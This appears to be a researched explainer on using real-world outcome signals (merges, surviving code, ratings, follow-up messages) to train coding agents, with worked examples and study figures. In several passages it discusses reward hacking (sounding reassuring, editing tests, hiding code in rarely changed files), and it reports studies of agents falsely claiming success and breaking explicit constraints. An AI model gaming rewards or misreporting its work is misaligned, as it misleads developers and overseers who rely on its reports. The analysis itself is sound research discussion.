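# Outcome signals from real work for training long-horizon AI agents

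## What is an outcome signal, and how does it differ from a reward in a training environment?

An outcome signal is a recorded event from real use that is evidence of whether an AI agent's work was good. Examples include a programmer keeping code the agent wrote, a customer complaining about its answer, or a customer cancelling a subscription months later. Companies that run agents collect these records in the normal course of business, and some now use them to train the next version of the agent. Most training of coding agents still happens in artificial copies of the work, where a program can score each attempt within minutes.

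### Agents, policies and verifiable rewards

An agent here means a language model that takes a series of actions with tools (editing files, running commands, sending messages) to finish a task. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor, 2026) describes this cycle for Composer, the coding model behind Cursor's code editor. The agent receives a request and a codebase inside an isolated container. It picks an action, the tool returns a result, and the agent picks its next action based on the request and everything since. It receives a reward at the end. A trajectory is the full record of one such run, including its requests, actions, tool results and replies.

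A policy is the same model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action. Given a bug report, a policy might assign 40% to opening the faulty file and 1% to deleting the failing test. Reinforcement learning changes these probabilities. The agent attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and an update to the model makes the actions in high-scoring trajectories more probable and those in low-scoring ones less probable. A single score at the end is enough, without a written-out correct solution, provided the score goes up when the work gets better.

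In a training environment, the reward is often verifiable, meaning that a program computes it automatically. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists proof checkers for formal logic, database lookups for factual questions, the final results of games, and unit tests for code as sources of such rewards. Unit tests are small programs that check whether software gives the expected output. To score an attempt, the code-repair environment in *CUA-SWE* (2026) starts from a clean copy of the project, applies only the permitted edits, rebuilds the application and runs the tests. The verifier rejects any attempt that changes the files used for grading.

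When no program can check an answer, developers train a second model on human preferences to score it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, advises against that wherever a program can do the check. A program gives the same score every time and costs almost nothing to run, and an agent cannot raise its score through flattery. The guide says such rewards are hard to game only if the program checks the same thing the developer wants. Passing tests roughly means that the bug is gone, but it may not mean that the customer is better off.

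### One bug fix and its signals

Suppose a developer at a software firm asks an agent to fix a bug that puts the wrong due date on some customers' invoices. The agent works for half an hour, and the project's tests pass a minute later. Within five minutes the developer replies that the fix looks good. The next day a colleague reviews the proposed code change (a pull request) and merges it into the project. Two weeks later somebody reverts part of the change because the new date logic broke a monthly report. Within a year the customer who complained about the invoices either renews the contract or leaves.

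These events are all evidence about the same half hour of work, but they conflict. A firm that stops recording at the merge records a clear success, while one that waits two weeks records a partial failure. Five properties help in judging how useful any such signal is for training.

One difference is that outcome signals are often missing in real work, whereas every attempt in a training environment gets a score. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examnes real use of OpenHands, a coding agent, in about 152,000 conversation segments, each consisting of one user request and the agent's work on it. Only 6% of the segments had a label for whether the pull request was merged, and 4% had one for how much of the agent's code survived into the merged version.

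Signals also differ in feedback latency, the time between an agent's action and the signal that evaluates it. In the example, latency ranges from one minute to one year, a factor of about half a million.

A signal also has to be attributable to the agent's work. This is partly a problem in training environments too. In *CUA-SWE*, every token the agent generated in a run receives the same credit, whether it belonged to the decisive edit or to a wasted search. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) is part of research on dividing that credit more finely among the steps. But in a training environment, the agent did all the work. In real work, as Wang and colleagues point out, several conversations may feed one pull request, and users push their own fixes before merging. By the time of the renewal, the invoice fix is one influence alongside price, competitors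 and the customer's own circumstances.

The fourth property is which cases are missing. Cursor's team notes that people also use its agent to answer questions, write plans and monitor long-running jobs. These uses may not end in a merge, so a training set built from merges would leave them out. A set built from replies leaves out users who don't reply. If the missing cases went better or worse than the recorded ones, the data has selection bias, and collecting more of the same records does not correct it.

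The last factor is how easily an agent can raise the signal without doing better work, which is known as reward hacking. This can happen without the agent intending it. If a confident closing summary gets more friendly replies than an honest list of doubts, training on replies will make confident summaries more likely.

The table shows how these properties apply to the example. The delays come from the example, but the other entries are judgements, and some would differ for another project.

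| Signal | How often it exists | How late it comes | How surely it is the agent's doing | Whose cases are missing | How easily an agent can game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable reward in a training environment | Every attempt | Minutes | Surely, though not which step | Tasks that no program can check | Easily where the tests have gaps |
| Tests in the developer's own project | Wherever the project has tests | 1 minute | Fairly surely | Projects with few tests | Easily if the agent may edit the tests |
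| Developer's reply | Often absent | 5 minutes | Fairly surely | People who leave without comment | Easily, by sounding reassuring |
| Merge | Only for work that ends in a pull request | 1 day | Partly, since people edit before merging | Questions, plans, throwaway scripts | With some effort, by looking tidy to a reviewer |
| Partial revert | Rare | 2 weeks | Partly, since plans also change | Faults that nobody noticed | With difficulty |
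| Renewal | Once per contract | Up to 1 year | Hardly at all | Users who do not hold the contract | Hardly at all |

One half-hour run has little effect on a renewal, the signal in the table's last row. That makes a renewal hard for an agent to fake (final column), but it also means a trainer can learn little about the run from it (fourth column). A trainer can learn more about a run from the quick signals, but they are easier for an agent to fake.

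The tests appear twice in the table because their results can be either outcome signals or verifiable rewards. An outcome signal can come from a program as well as a person, so a test result in real use is one. In a training environment, the builder controls which tests exist, whether the agent can change them, and how many times the agent may try.

### Eight attempts against one

That last kind of control matters more than it may seem to. If the invoice bug is put into a training environment, the trainer can restore the broken code and let the agent attempt the fix eight times. The attempts differ because the policy samples its actions from a probability distribution. If three attempts pass the tests and score 1, and five fail and score 0, the mean score is 0.375. Subtracting the mean from each score gives +0.625 for a pass and −0.375 for a failure. This difference is called the advantage,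 and it measures how much better or worse an attempt did than expected of this agent on this task. The update then makes the actions in each attempt more or less likely, in proportion to that attempt's advantage.

The method is called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Its original version also divides by the standard deviation of the eight scores, which would turn the two numbers into about +1.29 and −0.77. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argued for dropping the division because it gives extra weight to tasks that are almost always or almost never solved. Cursor's team also drops it, having found that it magnifies trivial differences between equally correct attempts.

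The group mean measures how hard the task is for the current agent, which no single score can do. If seven of eight attempts pass, passes are expected, so each earns an advantage of only +0.125. If only one passes, it earns +0.875. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for right-or-wrong rewards the size of the update equals the amount of disagreement within the group.

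The developer with the invoice bug asked once and got one fix. A group of one has no disagreement in it. Its mean is its own score, so the advantage comes out at zero whatever happened. A separate group of researchers, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, ran into this when they built a system that learns from the replies an agent gets while in use. For tasks in training environments they draw eight attempts each. For the conversational agent, where each prompt has only one response, they set the advantage equal to the raw reward: +1, 0 or −1, as judged by another model from the user's next message. (The users in their experiments were themselves simulated.)

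Training on the raw reward still favors actions that lead to good results, when averaged over enough requests, but it adds noise. Suppose half of all requests are easy, with a success rate of 7/8, and half are hard, with a rate of 1/8. Someone who sees one attempt per request can still subtract the overall average of 0.5, which leaves scores with a variance of 0.25. Of this, 0.11 comes from differences between attempts at the same task, which the agent can learn from. The other 0.14, more than half, comes from whether the request was easy or hard, and subtracting each task's own mean would have removed it. Real requests also differ in the patience of the person who sent them, which adds more noise.

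A firm could recover part of the baseline. Before GRPO, trainers commonly used a critic, a second model that predicts the expected score. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains that using group scores avoids the need for this model, which is typically as large as the policy itself. A firm with many past requests could train a critic to predict how often a fix of this sort gets merged, but the critic's errors would then pass into the updates. It could also rerun the agent on a saved copy of the invoice code and obtain eight different fixes. That would yield eight test results but still only one reply, one merge decision and one renewal, because only one fix reached anybody.

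Recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show, have the same obstacle. According to *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026), learning requires comparing several actions from the same starting point, but showing a person one item already changes the person.

### Why anyone wants the harder signal

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) makes the best-known argument for looking beyond the training environment. It objects to human prejudgement, in which an expert rates an agent's action before anyone has seen its consequences, because an agent trained on such ratings cannot discover strategies that the raters fail to appreciate. The paper instead proposes grounded rewards, which arise from the environment itself, such as exam results for a language tutor, resting heart rate and sleep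 for a health assistant, or measured tensile strength for an agent that designs materials. People can also supply grounded rewards. Someone who eats a cake and reports that it was good is describing a consequence, which an expert judging only the recipe would have to predict.

In the invoice example, the revert is grounded because something broke. The merge is closer to prejudgement, even though it happens in real use, because the colleague read the code and expected it to work.

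Silver and Sutton sketch a reward function that combines several signals rather than relying on one number such as profit. The function is itself a neural network. It selects and combines signals according to the user's goal, and the user's expressed satisfaction corrects it over time, so a small amount of human feedback would guide a large amount of learning from the world. They compare this to how people set targets for one another and revise them when they notice someone gaming the system, and they acknowledge that it guarantees nothing. They also concede that real consequences take time. A new drug still needs trials, for example, and they think such delays might slow AI systems' improvement of themselves.

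The argument for a ceiling is good, but the argument that grounded rewards would suffice in ordinary work is much weaker. Silver and Sutton's leading example is AlphaProof, a mathematics system that began with around a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system. But a proving system provides about as pure a verifiable reward as exists. It checks proofs quickly and exactly, and it permits as many attempts as the computing budget allows. AlphaProof's success is therefore no evidence that an outcome such as a contract renewal could train an agent. Silver and Sutton themselves observe that earlier agents, which mastered games in simulators, never progressed to "open-ended problems with a plurality of seemingly ill-defined rewards".

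In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain why Cursor trains its coding agent partly on users' reactions, even though the resulting signal is noisy and needs large batches. They write that code suits training environments unusually well because a faithful copy of a computer is comparatively easy to make. The person who directs the agent and judges the result is harder to copy: "It's much easier to simulate the computer than the person using it."

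Researchers try to simulate the user so that an agent can repeat the same task. In *MIMESIS* (2026), a model trained to imitate users plays the user, so the trainer can sample a group of complete conversations for one task and compare them, as with the eight bug fixes. Real people could not fill this role because training requires too many responses. A single training run in *UserRL* (2025) used about 2,000 tasks, 15 passes over them, 8 attempts per task and up to 16 turns per attempt, or up to about 4 million requests to the simulated user. Jackson and colleagues consider such work promising but argue that a simulated user always introduces some modelling error. It is hard to tell from *UserRL*'s results how large that error is, or even whether it makes agents seem better or worse than they are. When five doctoral students replaced the simulator in two of its test environments, the agents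 tended to do better with the students than with the simulated users, a result the paper calls preliminary.

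## What do accepted edits, merged pull requests and surviving code measure?

Before a colleague can merge the invoice fix, the developer has to accept the agent's edit and commit it (save it to the project's version history). In the months after the merge, other people working in the same file either leave the agent's lines unchanged or edit them. Someone could have rejected the code at each of these points, so its survival is some evidence in its favor. The strength of this evidence depends on whether each person looked at the code and what else they were considering.

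Acceptance is the weakest of these signals. A developer may accept an edit just to run it. Many agents write directly to the files, so accepting an edit only means not undoing it, and the record is the same whether or not the developer read it. Committing is a deliberate act, though people also commit half-finished work to have a safe point to go back to. A merge usually involves a second person. Whether code survives over time also depends on users, bug reports and colleagues who need it to do something else.

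### Code that reaches a commit

Measuring how much agent code gets committed requires a record of the code that doesn't. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) has this record because it uses sessions from developers who had installed Entire.io, an open-source tool that logs coding sessions. The tool stores each session's prompts, replies and tool calls, links them to the commits that followed, and marks whether the agent or the human wrote each committed line. The dataset covers almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public repositories (a repository stores a project's code and its history). Everyone in it chose to have their sessions logged in public, and Baumann and colleagues describe them as early adopters. About 69% of the data comes from a single agent, Anthropic's Claude Code. The dataset does not represent programmers whose code stays private, such as those at a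 bank.

Of all the code the agents wrote, 59.4% reached a commit. The share is 65.4% if code that the agents themselves later replaced is excluded. Suppose the agent writes 100 lines for the invoice fix, then replaces 20 of them after the developer complains. It has written 120 lines, of which 100 remain. If the developer commits 66 of those, 55% of everything the agent wrote has survived, or 66% of its net output. Before committing, developers deleted 29.8% of everything the agents wrote, which was most of the lost code. The agents overwrote another 8.1% themselves.

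Baumann and colleagues' breakdown excludes the quarter of sessions in which the human wrote all the committed code. In those sessions, the agent's job was often to explain code or run version-control commands. But if the agent sometimes wrote a patch that the developer discarded entirely, the true survival rate is lower than these figures.

In 41.1% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, which Baumann and colleagues call vibe coding. In these sessions, 65.0% of the agent's code reached a commit, compared with 55.9% in sessions where the human and agent shared the writing. The higher rate may come from code that better fits what users want, but it may also come from users checking the code less closely. Baumann and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that the agent does better work when left alone, which is the conclusion a trainer would draw by using survival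 as a reward.

Two of their other results bear on the choice but support different answers. They ran Semgrep, which scans code for known security weaknesses, on each project before and after every commit. Vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 findings per thousand added lines, compared with 0.15 for shared commits and 0.12 for human-only ones, as one would expect if users were accepting more flawed code. But users objected to the agent's work about equally often in every mode, so they had not stopped paying attention. They may object to problems they can see on the screen, such as a wrong total on an invoice, and miss flaws that are visible only in the code. Less scrutiny seems the more likely explanation, though people may also choose vibe coding for projects where such flaws are common anyway.

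### What a merge rate counts

Merges are easier to study than commits because GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code, publicly shows every pull request and whether it was merged. Much of the research uses one dataset, AIDev, which holds over 900,000 pull requests from five coding agents. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) examined the 33,596 of them that went to reasonably popular projects. Maintainers had merged 71.5%, closed 21.6% without merging and left 6.9% open. They merged 82.6% of the requests from OpenAI's Codex, but 53.8% of those from Cognition's Devin and 43.0% of those from GitHub Copilot.

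This is not a reliable ranking of the agents, because Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, got a different order starting from the same dataset. They kept only Python projects and only pull requests already merged or closed, which left 9,428 requests. The table shows the share merged for each agent, calculated from their counts, next to the probability of merging they estimated with a statistical model.

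| Agent | Closed requests | Raw share merged | Estimated merge probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 219 | 75.8% | 84.3% |
| Codex | 6,057 | 90.0% | 73.5% |
| Cursor | 541 | 53.8% | 63.9% |
| Copilot | 1,259 | 69.4% | 59.6% |
| Devin | 1,355 | 37.8% | 43.0% |

Codex has the highest raw share of pull requests merged, while Claude Code ranks first in a model that gives each repository its own baseline odds of merging and then compares the agents in a repository with an average baseline. If a project with lenient standards merges nearly all of the hundreds of Codex requests it receives, those requests raise Codex's raw share, but the model attributes most of that success to the project. The adjustment is sensible, but it doesn't settle which agent is first. Claude Code's odds of a merge were 1.9 times those of Codex, based on only 219 requests, and a gap of that size could easily be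 chance (p = 0.18).

Copilot and Devin also swap places between the two studies. Nachuma and Zibran divide by all requests, so open ones lower an agent's rate, and Copilot had an unusually large share still open. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues excluded open requests. Neither method is wrong, because an open request may be unwanted or may just not have been dealt with yet.

Pull request studies also start counting different agents' work at different stages. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) reports that a Codex user starts a task and reviews the result before opening a pull request, whereas Devin opens requests from its own account. A Codex user can therefore discard a bad patch before it becomes a pull request, and these studies will miss it. Suppose two equally good agents each write 100 patches, 60 of them sound, for projects that merge every sound patch and reject the rest.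 If the first agent's users discard 30 of its 40 bad patches before opening a request, its merge rate is 60 out of 70, or 86%. The second agent submits all its patches, so its merge rate is 60%. The typical Codex request also got a decision in under an hour, as one would expect if someone had already checked the patch.

The kind of work also matters, since an agent that mostly corrects documentation will get requests merged more easily than one that adds features. Requests credited to an agent can also include human work. Rahman and colleagues inspected 325 merged requests credited to an agent in AIDev. In 67.1% of them, the agent had made every substantive change. In 21.8%, the agent and a human had each made some, and in 6.2%, a human had made them all.

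*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoided several of these problems by comparing agent-assisted and human pull requests from the same developers in the same projects. It matched 567 pull requests that carried Claude Code's signature with 567 human ones. Maintainers merged 83.8% of the agent-assisted requests and 91.0% of the human ones. Of the merged requests, 54.9% of the agent-assisted ones and 58.5% of the human ones needed no further commits after submission. These results date from the spring of 2025, and the comparison doesn't account for which tasks the developers chose to give the agent.

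The other 45.1% of the merged requests are a problem for training because someone had to revise them first, and 47.7% of the revisions that Watanabe and colleagues classified were bug fixes. If a reviewer finds a bug in the agent's patch and merges the patch once it is corrected, the merge still counts as a success. A trainer who rewards the whole trajectory for that merge also rewards the agent for writing the bug. The 54.9% merged without revision overstates how often the agent's code needed no repair, since the count begins when the request opens and misses any repairs the developer made before that.

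Rejections are no more reliable than acceptances as a measure of quality. Watanabe and colleagues read all 92 rejected agent pull requests and found that 59 of them (64.1%) had been closed without explanation. Among the other 33, the most common reason, with 11 cases, was that the team had solved the problem another way. Five were opened only to trigger the project's automatic checks and were never meant to be merged. Four failed on technical grounds: two had a poor design, one was needlessly complicated and one broke something. A trainer who scored every rejection as bad work would be right about those four, but we don't know whether the same is true of the 59 unexplained rejections.

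Nachuma and Zibran modelled which pull requests get merged and found that merging was most strongly associated with whether anyone had reviewed the request. Large changes were less likely to be merged, as were requests where someone rewrote the branch's history during the review, which makes it hard for a reviewer to see what has changed. Whether the request touched any test files made no detectable difference after they controlled for the other factors. They also read 60 requests closely, half of them merged. In all 30 merged requests, a reviewer had asked for something concrete and got it. Of the 30 that were not merged, 10 failed because of a disagreement about design and only 2 because of failing automatic checks.

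It is hard to tell whether review makes merging more likely, because reviewers probably choose pull requests that already look promising. Still, the findings together suggest that a merge measures whether a change was wanted, was small enough to read and had someone available to answer questions. Correctness helps, but a maintainer can still reject correct code that doesn't suit the project.

### What happens to the code after the merge

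Developers merge code when they expect it to be good enough. Tracking the merged lines for some months should show whether they were right, which is worth checking because many people worry that agents write code that passes review but needs rewriting within weeks.

Studies of this kind usually report a hazard ratio. The hazard is the chance that a line which has lasted until today will be changed today. If 100 out of every 100,000 untouched human lines are changed on a given day, a hazard ratio of 0.83 means that 83 out of every 100,000 untouched agent lines are. A ratio below 1 means that agent code is changed later than human code, and a ratio above 1 means that it is changed sooner. The method can also use lines that nobody had changed by the end of the study, by counting them as having lasted at least that long.

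In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and colleagues followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 projects until the end of 2025, so every line was tracked for at least five months. They compared agent lines only with human lines in the same project. The hazard ratio for an agent line being changed, relative to a human line, was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.93). By the end, people had changed 28.0% of the agent lines and 34.5% of the human ones. This is evidence against the disposable-code theory, which predicts that agent lines will fare worst in the first two weeks. The hazard ratio for those weeks was 1.01, and agent lines were changed less often than human lines only after that.

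That result gives each pull request equal weight, regardless of size. When Rahman and colleagues gave each line equal weight instead, the ratio moved to 0.91 with an interval from 0.69 to 1.20, which is compatible with no difference or with a difference in either direction. The ratio moved because a few very large requests contain much of the code. One request from Devin added 36,537 lines to a single project, about two-fifths of all the Devin code in the study. People changed 4.8% of those lines, compared with 37.5% of the lines outside Devin's five largest requests. Whether Devin's code appears long-lived therefore depends mostly on whether this request is weighted by its number of lines or the same as any other request.

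The comparison is also weakened by differences in when the code was merged. Most of the Copilot and Codex requests date from the summer of 2025, while the typical human request is from April. Projects are busier in some months than others, so timing may explain part of the difference. When Rahman and colleagues compared only code merged into the same project in the same month, the ratio for the agents other than Devin rose from 0.76 to 0.96. Few project-months contained both kinds of code, so this estimate is imprecise, but it doesn't support the claim that agent code lasts longer.

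In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, the same three researchers (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tested how much the answer depends on choices like these. They took all 854,139 lines that the pull requests had added, including third-party and machine-generated code that the main analysis had left out. They ran 88 versions of the analysis, half for Devin and half for the other four agents together.

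For Devin, the result depended most on how the uncertainty was calculated. Of the 22 versions of the analysis that compare its code with human code across all projects, 15 find that people modified Devin's code sooner if each line counts as independent evidence. Lines aren't independent, because one maintainer's decision to run a formatting tool can change 5,000 of them. The usual remedy is to cluster the errors by repository, which treats lines from the same project as partly repeating each other. With that correction, only 3 of the 22 versions still find that Devin's code was modified sooner, about as many as when the labels are shuffled at random. No version finds this when the comparison stays within projects.

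In one of these versions, the ratio for Devin is 0.896. Treating the lines as independent gives an interval from 0.882 to 0.910, which would suggest that Devin's code lasts longer than human code. Clustering widens the interval to between 0.425 and 1.889, so the data are consistent with people changing Devin's code anywhere from less than half as fast as human code to nearly twice as fast.

Other choices that look technical also affect the results. Leaving in the third-party and generated code lowers that ratio from 0.896 to 0.389, because 96% of such code came from human requests, most of it in one bundled file that a project rewrote wholesale. Counting blocks of adjacent lines instead of single lines raises the ratio to 1.56. Some studies follow a line by its position in the file, so inserting a paragraph above it can make it look changed. Rahman and colleagues checked a sample by hand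 and found that 35.9% of the changes reported by that method had really happened, compared with 98.7% for a method that follows the line itself.

The results are more consistent for the agents that developers supervise more closely, mostly Copilot in this data. The size of the effect varies, but almost no version of the analysis shows people changing this code sooner than human code. So there is fairly good evidence that supervised agents don't produce disposable code, weak evidence that their code outlasts human code, and very little evidence about Devin either way.

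### Why a changed line is not a failed line

Even without these measurement problems, it would be unclear whether a trainer should want code to last. Somebody will eventually extend the invoice module to handle a second currency and change the agent's date logic along with the code around it. Such a change doesn't mean the fix was bad, which is why Rahman and colleagues treat a modification as neutral.

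The researchers also looked at why people made the changes. In the first study, 35.6% of the commits that modified agent code were bug fixes, compared with 32.5% for human code, and improvements and new features were slightly more common than fixes in both groups. These percentages are rough because the labels came from keywords in the commit messages, a method that agreed poorly with human judgement when the researchers later tested it. Many changes are more trivial than these. In one project, a single commit restyled 128 lines of Devin's code to satisfy an automatic style check. Most analyses would count 128 modifications, although only 17 of them altered the structure of the code.

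A line can also go unchanged because nobody has run it yet or because everybody is afraid to touch it, rather than because it is good. Rahman and colleagues tried to predict which files touched by agents would later change. The size of the file and its recent history were better predictors (0.78) than the words of the code (0.70), on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Survival seems to depend more on where code sits than on how well the agent wrote it, so an agent rewarded for survival could do well by putting its code in files that people rarely change.

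Counting only fixes comes closer to measuring failure than counting all changes. The reanalysis describes a study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, who counted only verified fixes to the same file within 30 days of the merge and found that agent pull requests were more likely than human ones to need one (an odds ratio of 1.62). Xia and Miller, whose work the reanalysis also covers, found that agent lines changed at about the same overall rate as human lines but underwent more corrective changes. Their result depends on how one decides that a change is corrective. Even so, it's quite possible that agent code lasts about as long as human code but that more of the changes to it are repairs.

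### When output doubles and the rates stay flat

Most of these comparisons assume that code is checked about as carefully as before, which is a less safe assumption when there is much more code to check. In July 2026, He et al. reported on 802 developers whose output doubled while merge and revert rates stayed flat. The flat rates suggest that the developers now do twice as much work of the same quality, but only if the checking stayed as careful.

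The table below uses invented numbers to illustrate other possible explanations. In each row, reviewers merge every sound pull request and some faulty ones, and people later find and revert some of the merged faulty code.

| Situation | Requests | Faulty requests | Faulty, stopped in review | Merged | Faulty, merged | Reverted later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 25 | 20 | 80 | 5 | 2 |
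| Output doubles, nothing else changes | 200 | 50 | 40 | 160 | 10 | 4 |
| Output doubles, checking is stretched | 200 | 80 | 40 | 160 | 40 | 4 |

All three rows have a merge rate of 80% and a revert rate of 2.5%, but 25% of the merged requests in the last row are faulty, compared with about 6% in the other two. In the last row, reviewers stop 50% of the faulty requests instead of 80%, and people later notice 10% of the faults that got past review instead of 40%. The merge and revert rates can't distinguish these cases because they depend both on how many faults there are and on how hard people look for them, and these can change at the same time.

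The flat merge rates are evidence against one version of the worry, that reviewers became lax while the requests stayed as good as before. In that case the merge rate would have gone up. If 50 of 200 requests were faulty and reviewers stopped only half of those, they would merge 175, or 87.5%. For the rates to stay flat while quality falls, the requests have to get worse at about the same pace as the checking gets weaker. Needing that coincidence makes the pessimistic reading less likely, but the coincidence is not far-fetched. A developer who submits twice as many patches has less time to read each one before sending it, and often has to review everybody else's patches too, with less time for those as well.

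Reverts are a poor safeguard here. Nachuma and Zibran declined to use them as a main outcome because projects also undo code during redesigns, and faulty code is reverted only if somebody notices the fault. A more direct test would be for reviewers to re-examine random samples of pull requests merged before and after the change, spending the same time on each and not knowing which period it came from. About 60 requests from each period would usually be enough to tell a fault rate of 6% from one of 25%.

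## What do ratings, follow-up messages, abandonment and retention measure?

The developer who asked for the invoice fix also leaves evidence outside the code. They may click a thumbs-up button, write another message or close the window, and months later they may stop paying. Unlike a colleague's merge, these events come from the person the work was for. But each can also happen for reasons unrelated to the agent's work, and the later it happens, the more such reasons there are.

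### Ratings

Users rate an answer by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button or choosing a number of stars. Companies usually treat the rating as the user's verdict on the answer, but few users give one. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied a coding agent in Cider, Google's internal code editor. The study sampled 372 developers who had each sent the agent more than ten requests in nine weeks. They rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, and only 2% of conversations contained a rating. Nam and colleagues attribute this to people not wanting to interrupt their work.

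Other products may get ratings more often. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) starts a statistical model from the assumption, not a measurement, that roughly 4% to 11% of satisfied users leave a rating. Users also choose whether to rate, so unusually good and unusually bad answers may be over-represented, as *Who's in Charge?* (2026) notes about the thumbs data from Anthropic's Claude.

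Even an honest rating may not measure whether the task succeeded. In *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control* (2024), people taught a language model to write robot code through conversation and rated its replies along the way. A user could rate a reply "good" because it followed their latest instruction, even if the code still didn't complete the task. Tasks also succeed despite bad ratings along the way. If a user rates one reply bad and the next one good, and the task then succeeds, the agent has a 50% approval rate and a 100% success rate.

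Ratings also vary with the user's mood and standards. In 2017 Amazon ran a contest, the Alexa Prize, in which owners of its Echo speakers talked to competing chatbots and rated them. *Data-Efficient Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2020) reports that some clearly bad conversations got good ratings and some good ones got bad ratings. The ratings did not correlate with users' verbal feedback.

Timing is another problem with ratings of agents' work. A developer who gives the invoice fix a thumbs-up after five minutes hasn't yet seen the monthly report break. When it breaks, the developer may well give a thumbs-down to whatever the agent is doing that day.

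### Follow-up messages

Users who never rate a response may still say what they think of it in their next message. A classifier, usually another language model, labels that message as a complaint, praise or a new request. Nam and colleagues had a model classify the sentiment of every message after the first in each conversation. It found negative sentiment in about 7% of turns and positive sentiment in about 1%. Together, these were 13 times as many turns as had ratings. When two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, the model's labels matched theirs 75% of the time. The team added a step for messages that were mostly pasted error logs, because the model had mistaken these for anger.

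In SWE-chat, the public dataset of coding sessions, Baumann and colleagues found pushback in 45.7% of turns, or 50.2% counting interruptions. The developers and agents differ from Google's, but much of the gap probably comes from the definition of pushback. Baumann and colleagues include corrections such as "Actually the API uses POST not GET", which a sentiment classifier could call neutral because it expresses no emotion. They also count rejections ("undo that") and failure reports ("it's still crashing").

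The correction category also includes messages from users who have changed their minds. The classifier's instructions give the example "on second thought, skip the tests", which a user might write after the agent has done exactly what they asked. A trainer who penalized the agent for every correction would therefore sometimes penalize it for following instructions.

The classifier, a fairly small model, also makes many mistakes. On 100 messages that people had labelled, it correctly identified whether a message was pushback 79% of the time and chose the right one of the four labels 67% of the time. If it is wrong about 21% of all messages, the true pushback rate could in principle be anywhere from 25% to 67%, depending on whether its errors are mostly false alarms or mostly missed pushback.

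How often users push back also depends on their skill. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) sorted chatbot users by skill and found failures in 24% of the least skilled group's conversations and 64% of the most skilled group's. But 85.6% of the failures in the least skilled group were invisible, meaning that the user gave no sign of noticing, compared with 22.1% in the most skilled group. These figures imply that failures that drew some reaction rose from about 3% of conversations to 50%, while invisible failures fell from about 21% to 14%. Much of the difference in complaints arises because experts notice more failures and say so, so a company that counted complaints would overestimate how much worse its agent served experts.

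### What developers complain about

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a stricter definition of a complaint. They studied 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories, of which about a quarter came from an earlier release of SWE-chat. A language model read each session and extracted episodes in which the developer's messages showed that the agent had departed from their instructions or intentions. A second pass removed almost half of the 29,896 candidates, including many in which the model had flagged something the agent did but the developer hadn't objected to it. Two experts checked 200 of the 16,118 remaining episodes and judged 93% of the sample to be real.

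The table shows the seven kinds of misalignment that Tang and colleagues identified. The shares add up to more than 100% because an episode can involve more than one kind.

| Kind of misalignment | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking an explicit constraint | 38.3% | Turning a minimal database change into a full migration |
| Misreading what the developer wanted | 27.0% | Building infinite scroll when the developer wanted separate pages |
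| Misreporting its own work | 22.6% | Claiming that an upload succeeded when it had failed |
| Faulty code | 17.8% | Breaking the build |
| Misdiagnosing the project | 11.6% | Blaming a cache for a fault in one file |
| Going beyond the request | 10.2% | Changing code in reply to a question |
| Faulty commands | 2.9% | Running a command on the wrong path |

Command-line sessions, most of them from SWE-chat, had about 5 episodes per 100 user turns, while Baumann and colleagues counted 46 pushback messages per 100. One episode can cover several messages, but a ninefold gap suggests that many of the messages they counted as pushback are ordinary steering.

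The episodes can show whether the agent stayed within its instructions and described its work honestly. A test suite often can't show this, because the tests may pass either way. Between February 2025 and April 2026, episodes per turn fell, but constraint violations and false reports made up a growing share of the episodes. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward correct code more than following constraints or reporting honestly, because correct code is easier to measure.

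The shares describe what developers complain about, which may differ from what goes wrong. A developer who spots a small bug may fix it in the editor without mentioning it, so the study probably undercounts faulty code compared with broken constraints. The agent isn't always to blame, since in 44.1% of the cases where it misread what the developer wanted, the developer had left out something important. Only 9.3% of episodes had a resolution visible in the log.

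### Learning from chat logs

Researchers outside the AI companies have mostly studied follow-up messages in two public collections of chatbot conversations. WildChat holds over a million conversations from people who let researchers publish their chats in return for free access to ChatGPT. LMSYS comes from a website where visitors compare models. Both contain far more complaints than praise, but estimates of how much feedback they contain vary widely. *WildFeedback* (2024) detected feedback in 12.8% of WildChat's multi-turn conversations, while *WildReward* (2026) classified 17% of follow-up messages as negative and 82% as neutral. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) labelled 109 conversations from the two collections by hand and found feedback in more than half of the later messages. It counted rephrasing a request or asking for missing information as negative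 feedback, which probably explains much of the difference.

Feedback is also hard to detect automatically. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to look for feedback in the conversations they had labelled. It found 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of its flags were correct.

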